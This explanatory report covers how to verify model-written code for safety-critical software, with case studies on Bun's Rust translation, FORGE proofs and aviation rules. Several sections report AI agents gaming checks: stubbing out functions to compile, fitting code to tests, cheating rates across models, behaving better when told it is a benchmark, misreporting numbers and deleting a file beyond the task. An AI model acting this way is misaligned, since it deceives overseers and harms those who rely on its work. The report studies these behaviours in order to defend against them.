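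Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents the first version of a benchmark that measures other qualities of code besides correct behavior. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Their criteria include a change's style, the quality of the tests that come with it, whether it follows the project's standards, and whether it stays within the scope of the task. If someone asks a model to raise the altitude warning from 2,500 to 3,000 feet, the model might change the number correctly but also rewrite a nearby function that didn't need changing. All the tests may still pass, but a maintainer could reject the change because somebody now has to check the rewritten function too.

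Scope matters even more in certified software, where each changed line may require a new review, new tests and updated trace links. Open-source maintainers don't usually ask for a trace from each line to a requirement, and they can accept a small risk of bugs and fix them later. A change that meets their standards could still be unacceptable at Level A.

### A second model as the reviewer

Monperrus's proposal to have other agents review model-written code depends on how useful those agents' reviews are. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, in which developers acted on many automated comments but also reported faulty, unnecessary and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

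*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6 percent of the changes suggested by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5 percent of those suggested by human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions also increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did. Rejected suggestions aren't necessarily wrong, but someone still has to read and evaluate them.

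Giving human reviewers a model's suggestions can help less than their combined strengths would suggest. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports that 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without automated reviews. The automated reviews drew their attention to particular places in the code, and they found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones. They did not save time or become more confident. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews at Meta took longer when reviewers saw a model's suggested fixes, because they felt obliged to check them. This slowdown disappeared once the company showed the fixes only to the code's author by default.

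A second reviewer helps less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each find 80 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they always miss the same errors, they miss 20 percent, as many as one reviewer would alone.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows where models are likely to miss the same things. It describes small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. In one set, the code was wrong only because it broke a convention of its field. For example, an aircraft needs maintenance after a certain number of flight hours or flights, whichever comes first, but the faulty function waited until the aircraft had reached both limits. The code is internally consistent, and nothing in it reveals the mistake.

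Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how obscure the convention was. One model reviewed a function that estimated interest rates between known values five times. Each time, it raised a concern about sorting, missed the wrong formula and declared the code correct. Detection rates varied just as widely in a further experiment with four models from three families, so using a model from another company doesn't guarantee that a bug will be caught. A person who didn't know the convention would probably miss the error too, but someone who knew it from their work, such as an aircraft maintenance engineer reviewing maintenance software, would catch it.

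Researchers can have the same problem when they evaluate AI reviewers. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied how Claude 5.5 models review plausible but incorrect changes. For one of their questions, one Claude model drafted the reference answers and another checked them. The same two models then classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications. If both models misunderstood a change, the evaluation could count a wrong review as right.

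A second model might narrowly meet DO-178C's condition of independence because it isn't the author, but that condition relies on people bringing different knowledge to the work. If both models receive only the sentence about the autopilot, both may assume that the check runs ten times a second. DO-330's advice on comparing a tool with its checker is a better guide because it focuses on anything the two share that could cause the same mistake. For models, that could include training data, the prompt and any explanation the first model passes to the second. Detailed low-level requirements give a human or model reviewer something to check the code against besides their own assumptions.

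### Can human review carry the load?

Depierre argues that review can't make unreliable code generation worthwhile. He estimates that a developer who reviews everything properly could add a few thousand lines a day at best, and more realistically fewer than 1,000, however quickly the model writes. Better models don't remove this limit as long as a person has to read all the code. He also objects to recommending models for shell scripts, where a single wrong character can delete files and is hard to spot.

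ezyang, who works on the machine learning software PyTorch, sees review mainly as a way for people to agree on how a system should work, rather than as a way to find bugs. If a colleague submits model-written code with pointless error checks, he comments on them mainly because the colleague should have known they were pointless. He expects authors to understand what they submit, and to have the model try again until the change is obviously correct. This would also address a concern in Rahman and colleagues' survey, where 29 percent of respondents said they would pause a review of a model-written change if it was unclear who was responsible for it, compared with 15 percent for a human-written change.

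Glyph, in *What Is Code Review For?*, agrees that review is a social activity but reaches the opposite conclusion about models. Reviewers teach colleagues, who then make fewer mistakes, but a model doesn't learn from a comment in any lasting way. He therefore wants programmers to add an automatic check whenever they notice an error in model-written code, rather than rely on review to catch the next one. The two positions are compatible if a person is responsible for each change. The reviewer can teach that person, and automatic checks can catch mistakes that the model keeps repeating.

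Depierre's limit is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to release model-written code as fast as a model can produce it, but it matters much less for flight or nuclear software. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read 100,000 lines in 250 hours. The independent checking of Sizewell B's software, which was about that size, took 250 person-years. Such projects have time for several people to read every line, even slowly and more than once, provided that the model doesn't produce far more code than the requirements need.

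For them, the low detection rates are a bigger worry than the reading time. But close reading can also expose mistakes in what the code was supposed to do. At Sizewell B, many comments from the independent source code analysis led to changes in the requirements or specifications. People had written that code, and no comparable figures exist for model-written code. Still, wrong requirements have caused more trouble in avionics than wrong code, and an engineer who knows the aircraft is well placed to notice wrong requirements. The same engineer may easily overlook a subtle coding error in a program that reads well, so a project needs other ways to find such errors.

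## Tests, analysis and proof for code that nobody reads in full

Automatic checks can cover far more code than a reviewer can read. The table lists five kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what a person still has to read after each.

| Check | What a pass shows | What a person still has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | The program gave the expected results on the chosen inputs | The tests, and enough of the code to see that it doesn't merely fit them |
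| Comparison with a reference program | Both programs gave the same results on the inputs tried | Each difference, to decide which program is right |
| Static analysis | The tool found no violation of the rules it checks | The warnings, and the code against its requirements |
| Bounded model checking | No input breaks a stated property within a limited number of steps | The property, the assumptions and the limit |
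| Proof | No input that the assumptions allow breaks a stated property | The property and the assumptions |

### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript and TypeScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. But Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, and translating them by hand would have taken a small team about a year.

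Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he had Claude do the work in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. The translation had four stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide and also drew up a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Other Claude agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them.
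2. After a trial with three files, the agents translated all 1,448, with about 64 agents working at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections.
3. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents fixed in the same way.
4. They got Bun's commands to run, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

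Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Rust version. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The agents didn't delete or skip any tests, and Sumner himself confirmed that the tests were running.

The finished change added more than a million lines. Sumner read a lot of the new code alongside the Zig version. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions and enforcing the guide. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

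The reviewing agents saw only the change and none of the author's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation couldn't mislead them. One reviewer noticed that the new code would free memory while a library was still using it, a bug the compiler had not reported. But all the agents were Claude models, so they may still have tended to miss some of the same errors.

### What Bun's tests missed

By July 2026, Bun's developers knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and had fixed them all. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but has a different meaning. One of them, in simplified form, was:

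```
assert(insert(file) == expected);           Zig
debug_assert!(insert(file) == expected);    Rust
```

The Zig line and the Rust line both insert a file into a list and check the result. Zig always performs the insertion, but Rust removes its whole line, including the insertion, from release builds. The feature that depended on the list therefore worked in the developers' test builds and failed for some users. DO-178C guards against this kind of failure by requiring tests on the executable itself.

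Another fault affected text files with an odd number of bytes. The Zig version ignored the last byte, while the Rust version crashed. In a third case, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the Zig code used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

A test suite written for one language mainly covers the mistakes people make in that language. The assertion mistake was impossible in Zig, so there was no reason to test for it. Bun's tests were also unusually extensive, and most projects could not rely on theirs as much.

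The translated version has since had a good deal of use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has included it since June 2026, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that hadn't yet been released in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes.

Bun's experience is good evidence that tests can support the release of model-written code that nobody has read in full, at least when the developers can repair faults afterwards. A flight control team would also have to trace every test and every line of code to a requirement, and Bun's suite was never meant to provide those links. Nineteen faults in the first two months would also be far too many for an aircraft.

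### Passing tests without doing the task

Early in the Bun project, Sumner asked the agents to get all the parts to compile. When a function had errors, some agents replaced it with an empty stand-in, which would compile, and wrote long comments justifying the workaround. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem disappeared within a few hours.

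Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A team that relies on tests is exposed to it because a passing test is exactly what a cheating agent produces. Suppose an agent has to write the altitude warning and can see that the tests use 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet. It could write:

```
Warning := Altitude = 2501;
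```

The warning stays off at 2,499 and 2,500 feet and comes on at 2,501, so every test passes. The tests make the single condition both true and false, so they also achieve full MC/DC. But the warning would be off at 10,000 feet. Testers choose values around a threshold because they expect that a programmer trying to meet the requirement may get the threshold slightly wrong. Those values give much less protection against code written to fit the tests. Anyone who read the line would see the problem immediately, and a hidden test at 10,000 feet would also expose it.

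### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Not all of the scenarios involve programming. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

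| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best models are less certain than they look in the table. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Even the lowest rate would matter on a large project, because a team that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 1,000 tasks like these could expect about eight cases of cheating and wouldn't know which tasks they were in.

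A model may also behave better in a test than at work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. In other runs, Claude Fable 5.2 described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code. The difference was large enough to matter, so a reviewer who read only the model's summary would have been misled.

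Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

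On a project like Bun, where dozens of agents work on the same code, removing a rejected cheat from the shared record may therefore be safer than leaving it there with a label. Teams can also keep some tests where the agents can't read them, as StrongDM does with many of its scenarios. They have to block agents' access to other sources of answers too. NIST, the US standards institute, found agents solving benchmark tasks, including some in SWE-bench Verified, with information they were not supposed to have.

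### Comparing the code with a program that already works

An existing program can serve as a reference for a new one. Testers can run both on millions of generated inputs, most of which no agent has seen, and compare the results, much as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. This would probably have caught Bun's crash on files with an odd number of bytes, because the Zig version handled them without trouble.

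Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used GCC as a reference when he had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, as he describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). The compiler, about 100,000 lines of Rust, eventually compiled the Linux kernel. At first, the compiled kernel did not work, and Carlini could not tell which of its many source files the new compiler had translated wrongly. He therefore wrote a script that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the selected files were probably fine. If it failed, the script could compile some of them with GCC instead and try again, to narrow down which files were causing the failure.

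Nobody had to read the compiler's code to find these faults. But a working kernel is weak evidence that the compiler handles other programs correctly. Most of the LLVM bugs that Marcozzi and colleagues examined changed none of the 309 Debian packages, and a compiler only a few weeks old is likely to have many more bugs than LLVM. Random programs like those Csmith generates would be a harder test, with GCC again supplying the expected results.

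The comparison doesn't cover inputs that nobody tried, and it can carry the reference program's mistakes into the new one. One of Bun's faults began as an error in the Zig code, which could read or write one place beyond the end of a list. The agents copied the error, and people noticed it only because the temporary value of 64 made the end of the list much easier to reach, and Rust stopped the program there instead of letting it overwrite other memory.

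Some differences are improvements. One of Bun's tests fed it a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because reading such a file used to exhaust the call stack. The Rust version used less stack space and could read the file, so the test failed. A person has to decide whether the old result was intended, either when the test fails or beforehand in a written requirement.

New flight software may have no earlier program to compare it with. A team could ask two models to write the same function and compare the results. Differences would show the team where a decision still had to be made, but the comparison would miss any assumption that both models shared.

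### Static analysis and the MISRA C++ snapshot

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Some, such as Astrée, can prove that certain errors never occur. Others look for violations of a coding standard, such as MISRA's rules for C++, which restrict conversions between signed and unsigned numbers. Such conversions caused GCC's mistaken result that 1 is greater than 255.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow these rules when asked. He gave five free chatbots the same prompt, which asked for C++ code for popular checksum algorithms (used to detect errors in received data) and required full compliance with MISRA C++. He checked the code against the 2008 edition of the rules with PC-lint Plus, a commercial tool.

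| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Different rules broken | Did the code build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | 8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | 4 | No, two errors |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | 9 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | 14 | Yes, with warnings |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | 9 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations didn't build. Of the 155 violations, 44 concerned automatic conversions between signed and unsigned numbers.

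Umer's result can't show which models write safer code today. Developers have since replaced the models he tested several times. He used only one answer from each chatbot, and the chatbots chose different algorithms. The violation counts are also a poor measure of danger. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, in which the tool counted each of several harmless numbers more than once.

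Asking a model to follow coding rules doesn't show that its code complies, but a conventional tool can check this in seconds. The tool's warnings also identify specific errors for the model to correct. When Umer quoted one violated rule and the faulty line to ChatGPT, it fixed the problem.

A program can follow every coding rule and still do the wrong thing. PC-lint Plus has no information about autopilots, so it couldn't flag a function that disconnects the autopilot after one second instead of two. The reviewer can leave checking the conversions to the tool and concentrate on whether the code meets its requirement.

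### Checking every input up to a limit

Bounded model checking covers every input, but only for a limited number of steps. The engineer states a property, such as "no calculation overflows". The tool turns the program's first steps into a formula, and a solver like those used for seL4 searches for inputs that break the property.

For example, with a limit of one call, the tool would soon report the overflow that a failed sensor can cause in the autopilot function described earlier. If an engineer then added a check that rejects impossible airspeeds and ran the tool again with a limit of 100 calls, it would report no errors.

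`count` can still overflow, because the function adds 1 to it each time the readings disagree and keeps adding after it has disconnected the autopilot. A 32-bit `count` would overflow after about 2.1 billion disagreements in a row, which would take nearly seven years at ten calls a second.

No flight lasts that long, so the fault is harmless here, but a counter that increased a million times a second would overflow in about 36 minutes. A proof has to cover every value that `count` could reach, so the tool couldn't complete it until the programmer made the function stop counting at 20.

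The limit can also make a check meaningless. Suppose the property is that the autopilot disconnects after 20 disagreements in a row. With a limit of ten calls, 20 disagreements can never happen, so even a function that does nothing would pass. Someone therefore has to read the limit as well as the property.

### FORGE: from prose to code to proof

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine several of these checks in FORGE, a system for safety-critical software in which a model writes Java and other tools try to prove things about it. Developers don't have to read the proofs or the mathematical models behind them. FORGE works in a loop:

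1. People write a numbered list of requirements in English.
2. A language model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, writes the Java code. It also records which requirement each part implements.
3. Conventional tools check that the code compiles, that every requirement has some code, and that the code uses only a restricted part of Java.
4. Conventional programs extract a state machine from the Java. This is a diagram of the modes a system can be in, such as "moving" and "turning", and the events that take it from one to another. They then produce three formal descriptions of the program.
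5. Three tools check these descriptions. Dafny checks each change of mode against conditions that must hold before and after it. FDR4 looks for situations in which the program gets stuck or loops internally forever. Isabelle proves that every mode has a way to continue and that certain facts always remain true.
6. Another check looks for proofs that succeeded only because there was nothing to prove.
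7. If anything fails, FORGE translates the failure into an instruction for the model, which corrects the Java. The loop then starts again from the third step.

The sixth step was necessary because an early version of FORGE produced conditions that were just "true". Any program meets such a condition, so the first attempt would have passed.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on control software for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks. The programs had between 221 and 618 lines of Java.

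| What the model received | Runs | Runs that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements and instructions, with one attempt | 30 | 0 |
| Feedback from the compiler and the extraction tools | 15 | 0 |
| The same feedback, plus the results of the proof tools | 15 | 15 |

With the full feedback, every run succeeded on the second or third attempt. The tools took about one to 15 minutes per run, excluding the time the model spent writing. The comparison is convincing evidence that the runs succeeded because of the proof tools' feedback, and not just because the model could try again.

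These failures are weaker evidence that the first attempts would have behaved badly. All ten first attempts at the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, which has no effect on how a robot moves. All ten for the chemical detector failed to compile. Isabelle also rejected the detector's final mode because it offered no way to continue. That was harmless in the Java program, which had finished its work, but the model had to add an idle step before the proof would succeed.

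### What FORGE leaves unproved

FORGE's proofs cover much less than the requirements do. Its requirements check can find a requirement that has no code, but Wei and colleagues note that it can't determine whether the code implements a requirement correctly. FORGE also derives the conditions for Dafny from the Java code. If a robot should turn one meter before an obstacle and the model wrote ten centimeters, the condition could contain the same wrong distance, and the proof could still succeed. Someone has to compare such numbers with the requirements.

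FDR4 can only examine a finite number of cases, so Wei and colleagues restricted some variables to 0 and 1. As with bounded model checking, the result holds only within that restriction.

The proofs also apply to descriptions extracted from the Java, and nobody has proved that the extraction preserves the program's meaning. The extraction scripts have roughly 9,000 lines, many times more than any program they helped check. A company could reuse them on many projects, but under DO-178C it would probably have to qualify them before it could drop other checks. Wei and colleagues describe FORGE's output as evidence for an assurance engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined". The Java would still have to be compiled, and none of the proofs covers compilation.

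One reason for using Java was that models had done badly in languages designed for proof. Wei and colleagues cite DafnyComp, a benchmark on which the success rate fell by 92 percent when a proof had to combine several functions. On CLEVER, a benchmark in the proof language Lean, models solved only about one of 161 problems from start to finish.

Newer models have improved on those results. Both models that Henniger and colleagues tested completed every Djinnlang proof, but there were only three specifications, too few to establish a success rate. A proof that succeeds for the wrong specification is more dangerous than a failed proof, which wastes time and money.

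### A proved program that does the wrong thing

Sorting a list is a simple task, and it is still easy to specify badly. This is a complete sorting program in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The first line declares `Sort`, which takes a list of whole numbers, `a`, and returns another, `b`. The second line is the contract, which requires that no number in `b` be greater than a later one. The last part is the program, which ignores `a` and returns an empty list.

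Dafny accepts a sorting program that always returns an empty list if the contract requires only that the result be in order. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets its contract for every possible input. The proof is valid, but the program is useless because the contract doesn't require the result to contain the original numbers.

Repairing the contract takes some care. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3:

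| Added condition | A wrong result that the contract still allows |
|---|---|
| None | An empty list |
| The result has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| The length is the same, and the same numbers appear in both | 1, 1, 3 |
| Each number appears equally often in both | None |

Dafny expresses the last condition as `multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. With this line added, only 1, 3, 3 is acceptable.

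The same gap can occur in SPARK, a subset of Ada that companies use for safety-critical software and that AdaCore supports with a proof tool. A SPARK procedure typically sorts an array in place, so it couldn't return an empty list, but it could fill the array with zeros and still satisfy a contract that requires only the right order.

A human programmer is unlikely to write either program, because programmers know what sorting means. An agent whose only goal is a successful proof might write one, just as some agents on the Bun project replaced functions with empty stand-ins. Incomplete contracts therefore matter more when a model writes the code and nobody reads it.

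FORGE's check for empty proofs wouldn't catch the flaw in the original contract, which does state a real condition. Djinnlang's first proof would catch it, because it requires every input to have only one acceptable output, and that contract allows both an empty list and 1, 3, 3. But a contract that put the smallest number first would pass Djinnlang's check even if the requirement called for the largest first. Somebody who knows what the list is for has to read the contract to find that mistake.

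## Rules and working practice for model-written code

If a language model writes a C function that compares two airspeed readings, the aircraft runs ordinary C code with no AI in it. Most new aviation rules about AI cover trained neural networks that run on board. A company that uses a model to write code therefore has to work mainly with older rules, although MISRA has addressed model-written code directly.

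### MISRA C: the same rules as for handwritten code

MISRA C restricts programmers to a subset of C in which mistakes are less likely. Its 2025 edition has 223 guidelines, 47 of them advisory, according to *MISRA* (Banks, 2025), a set of slides by the chair of the MISRA C working group. A company can formally set an advisory guideline aside in a document called a guideline reclassification plan. MISRA publishes a ready-made plan for code from conventional generators.

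In Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the tool supplier Perforce says the relaxations of MISRA C rules are for code "never read or modified by a human". For example, a code generator can ignore the rule against names that look alike because one has the letter l where the other has the digit 1.

Model-written code doesn't get this treatment. *Parasoft Expedites Support for New MISRA C:2025 Compliance Standard* (DEVOPSdigest, 2025), a press release from the tool vendor Parasoft, reports that the new edition treats AI-generated code like handwritten code and recommends against applying the relaxations to it. In Parasoft's wording, this is a recommendation, not a ban. MISRA's introduction to its code generation guidelines makes a similar distinction. It defines an automatic code generator as a tool that translates a diagram drawn by the rules of a modelling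 language, and an English prompt is not such a diagram.

In *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, Rozenau (2025), a Parasoft employee and member of the working group, says the group's reason is that language models lack the deterministic guarantees of conventional generators. A stronger reason is that engineers can review the diagram behind a conventional generator's code. Code from a language model has no such diagram, so engineers have to read the code itself and need the rules that make it readable.

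The same problem arises with testing. MISRA notes that ISO 26262 lets engineers run unit and integration tests on the diagram, as long as they also do back-to-back testing to compare the diagram with the generated code. Nobody can run an English prompt, so a team using a language model has nothing to compare the code with.

Banks stresses that companies should apply MISRA C within a documented process that meets a standard such as DO-178C or ISO 26262. Better prompts can reduce the number of violations. *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes an experiment with four models and 26 C++ tasks, in which the prompts included short instructions about the rules each model broke most often. Even with an 83% reduction, a team would still need a conventional checker to find the remaining violations.

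### Where the authorities stand

The FAA does not appear to have published a rule specifically about airborne code written by language models. Its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that the agency's existing rules and guidance "did not contemplate" AI but are general enough to apply. Companies are responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". A company that follows DO-178C would therefore have to meet the same objectives whether a person or a model wrote the code.

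The FAA also planned a policy statement on disclosure. Companies that use AI in their systems, or to develop documents, would tell the agency early and discuss how to get approval. The roadmap scheduled a draft for late 2024, but no final version appears to be public. Early disclosure is still sensible, because a company that waits could learn too late that the FAA wants more evidence.

In its *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), the FAA tells companies to coordinate with the agency if they plan to develop any technology based on AI or machine learning "in their design". A neural network that recognizes runways clearly falls under this item. An ordinary C function written by a model probably doesn't, because the finished design contains no AI.

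*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper by the European Union's aviation safety agency for a September conference of aviation authorities, discusses AI tools used by approved organizations. It says a tool might not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C applies the same principle to conventional tools. But this is a discussion paper, not a rule, and it doesn't define full verification, so it's unclear how much a review counts when reviewers miss many errors.

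EASA's formal proposals mainly concern AI as part of a system. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would extend this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA was still moving toward those requirements by September 2026. A draft concept paper, released for comment in June, covers further AI techniques and operations with no human user present.

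SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), to guide work on aeronautical systems "implemented with machine learning". ELISA lists publication as planned for the end of 2026. Judging by its title, the standard wouldn't apply to an ordinary C function just because a model wrote it.

NASA already requires projects to use the same standards and processes for generated source code as for handwritten code, so it makes little difference which category model-written code belongs to. The contribution guidelines of F´, an open-source flight software framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), give more specific advice. Contributors must disclose which tool they used, which parts of the code it helped with and how much they changed its output. They must also review and test everything, and they remain accountable for the code they submit. These guidelines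 cover contributions to one project and don't set requirements for NASA missions.

The software part of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, before language models were writing production code, so carmakers have to apply its general requirements for reviews, tests and tools to that code. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The draft ISO 22440, which has an appendix on AI tools, may eventually give more guidance on models used in development. In medicine, the main software standard, IEC 62304, dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. Neither the original nor the amendment has rules for language models, and the checks the standard requires depend on how much harm the software could do.

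### Claude's commands for a Mars rover

In December 2025, JPL used Claude to plan two drives for Perseverance, its rover on Mars. A mistake could have stranded the rover. An earlier one, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. A signal from Earth takes about 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody can steer the rover directly. Human planners normally choose waypoints no more than 100 meters apart and send the whole plan at once.

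Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* and JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describe the process:

1. Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analyzed images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, looking for hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It built a route from ten-meter segments, criticized its own plan and revised the waypoints.
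4. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a special-purpose language for rovers.
5. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that checked more than 500,000 variables, including its expected positions along the route.
6. They reviewed the plan, made minor changes and sent it to Mars.

In one change, the engineers divided the route through a narrow corridor more finely than Claude had, because pictures from the ground showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than those from orbit. JPL writes that the model used the same imagery as human planners, but according to Anthropic, Claude hadn't seen the ground-level pictures. If Anthropic is right, the engineers improved the plan with information Claude didn't have, and Claude probably wouldn't have made the same change by checking its own work again.

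Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10. The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time it takes to plan a route, but after two drives that is still tentative.

Claude wrote command sequences, not flight software. The rover's existing software carried them out, and its navigation system could still steer around obstacles between waypoints. Each sequence was for one drive in one place, so engineers could simulate that drive before sending the commands. An autopilot function has to work for every combination of readings on every flight, and nobody can simulate them all. The two drives are therefore weak evidence about how well a model would write flight software. They do show a team using a model's output in a costly, remote operation without relying on the model to be right.

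### A review plan for 500 lines at Level A

The plan below is based on the rules and evidence above, but no authority has approved it. It assumes that a model writes a 500-line C function that monitors two airspeed sensors and disconnects the autopilot when they disagree. The right-hand column shows what a team could relax if a software failure would have only minor effects.

| Step | At Level A | At Level D |
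|---|---|---|
| Requirements | People approve the high-level and low-level requirements | People approve the high-level requirements |
| Coding rules | A conventional tool checks the code against MISRA C, without the relaxations for generators | Optional |
| Source review | An independent engineer reads every line against the low-level requirements | Optional |
| Tests | Testers derive them from both levels of requirements and run them on the executable | Testers derive them from the high-level requirements and run them on the executable |
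| Structural coverage | The tests achieve MC/DC | Not required |
| Analysis and proof | Tools check stated properties, the longest running time and stack use | Mostly optional, but the software must still work on its intended computer |
| Object code | Engineers look for untraceable code and verify it | Not required |

**Requirements.** The earlier one-sentence requirement told the autopilot to disconnect if the readings disagreed by more than 20 knots for two seconds. Before the model writes any code, engineers could turn that sentence into these low-level requirements:

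- The check runs every 0.1 seconds.
- The readings are in tenths of a knot, and a difference of 200 or less counts as agreement.
- One agreement sets the count of disagreements back to zero.
- If either sensor reports a fault, the function sets the count to zero and raises a separate alarm.
- The function disconnects the autopilot at the 21st disagreement in a row, which comes exactly two seconds after the first.
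- The count stops at 21.

A model can draft this list and look for gaps in it, but someone who knows the aircraft has to decide questions such as whether a single agreement should reset the count.

The model receives the approved requirements and the coding standard, and labels each part of its code with the requirement it implements. The F´ guidelines recommend telling models to avoid "magic numbers", unexplained values in the code. In this function, 21 should be a named constant that refers to its requirement. The team records which model it used and which files the model wrote.

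An engineer reads the model's code, corrects it or has the model correct it, and submits it. This engineer then counts as the author, so someone else has to do the independent review. The coding-rule checker runs before that review.

At no more than 400 lines an hour, reviewing 500 lines takes at least 75 minutes, so the reviewer should split the work into two sessions. Because reviewers miss many errors, a second reader with different knowledge, such as an engineer who works on airspeed sensors, would be worth another 75 minutes. The reviewers need the requirements but not the model's explanation of its code, which could lead them to accept a wrong line. If a line doesn't correspond to any requirement, either it should be deleted or somebody has to approve a new requirement for it.

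**Tests.** The testers work from the requirements and don't look at the code. These are some of their tests:

| Sequence of readings | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 20 disagreements, then an agreement | Autopilot stays on |
| 21 disagreements | Autopilot disconnects at the last one |
| 20 disagreements, one agreement, 20 disagreements | Autopilot stays on |
| 21 differences of exactly 20.0 knots | Autopilot stays on |
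| 21 differences of 20.1 knots | Autopilot disconnects at the last one |

The third test would expose code that lowers the count by one after an agreement instead of resetting it. Such code would disconnect the autopilot at the second disagreement after the agreement.

A second model could draft the tests, provided it is given only the requirements, but a person should confirm every expected result. The model that writes the code shouldn't have access to the tests, so it can't fit the code to them.

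**Coverage.** Models tend to add needless error checks, and code that the tests don't run may be one of them. Asking the model for a test that runs the check would raise the coverage figure, but the check still wouldn't trace to a requirement. It's usually better to delete the check.

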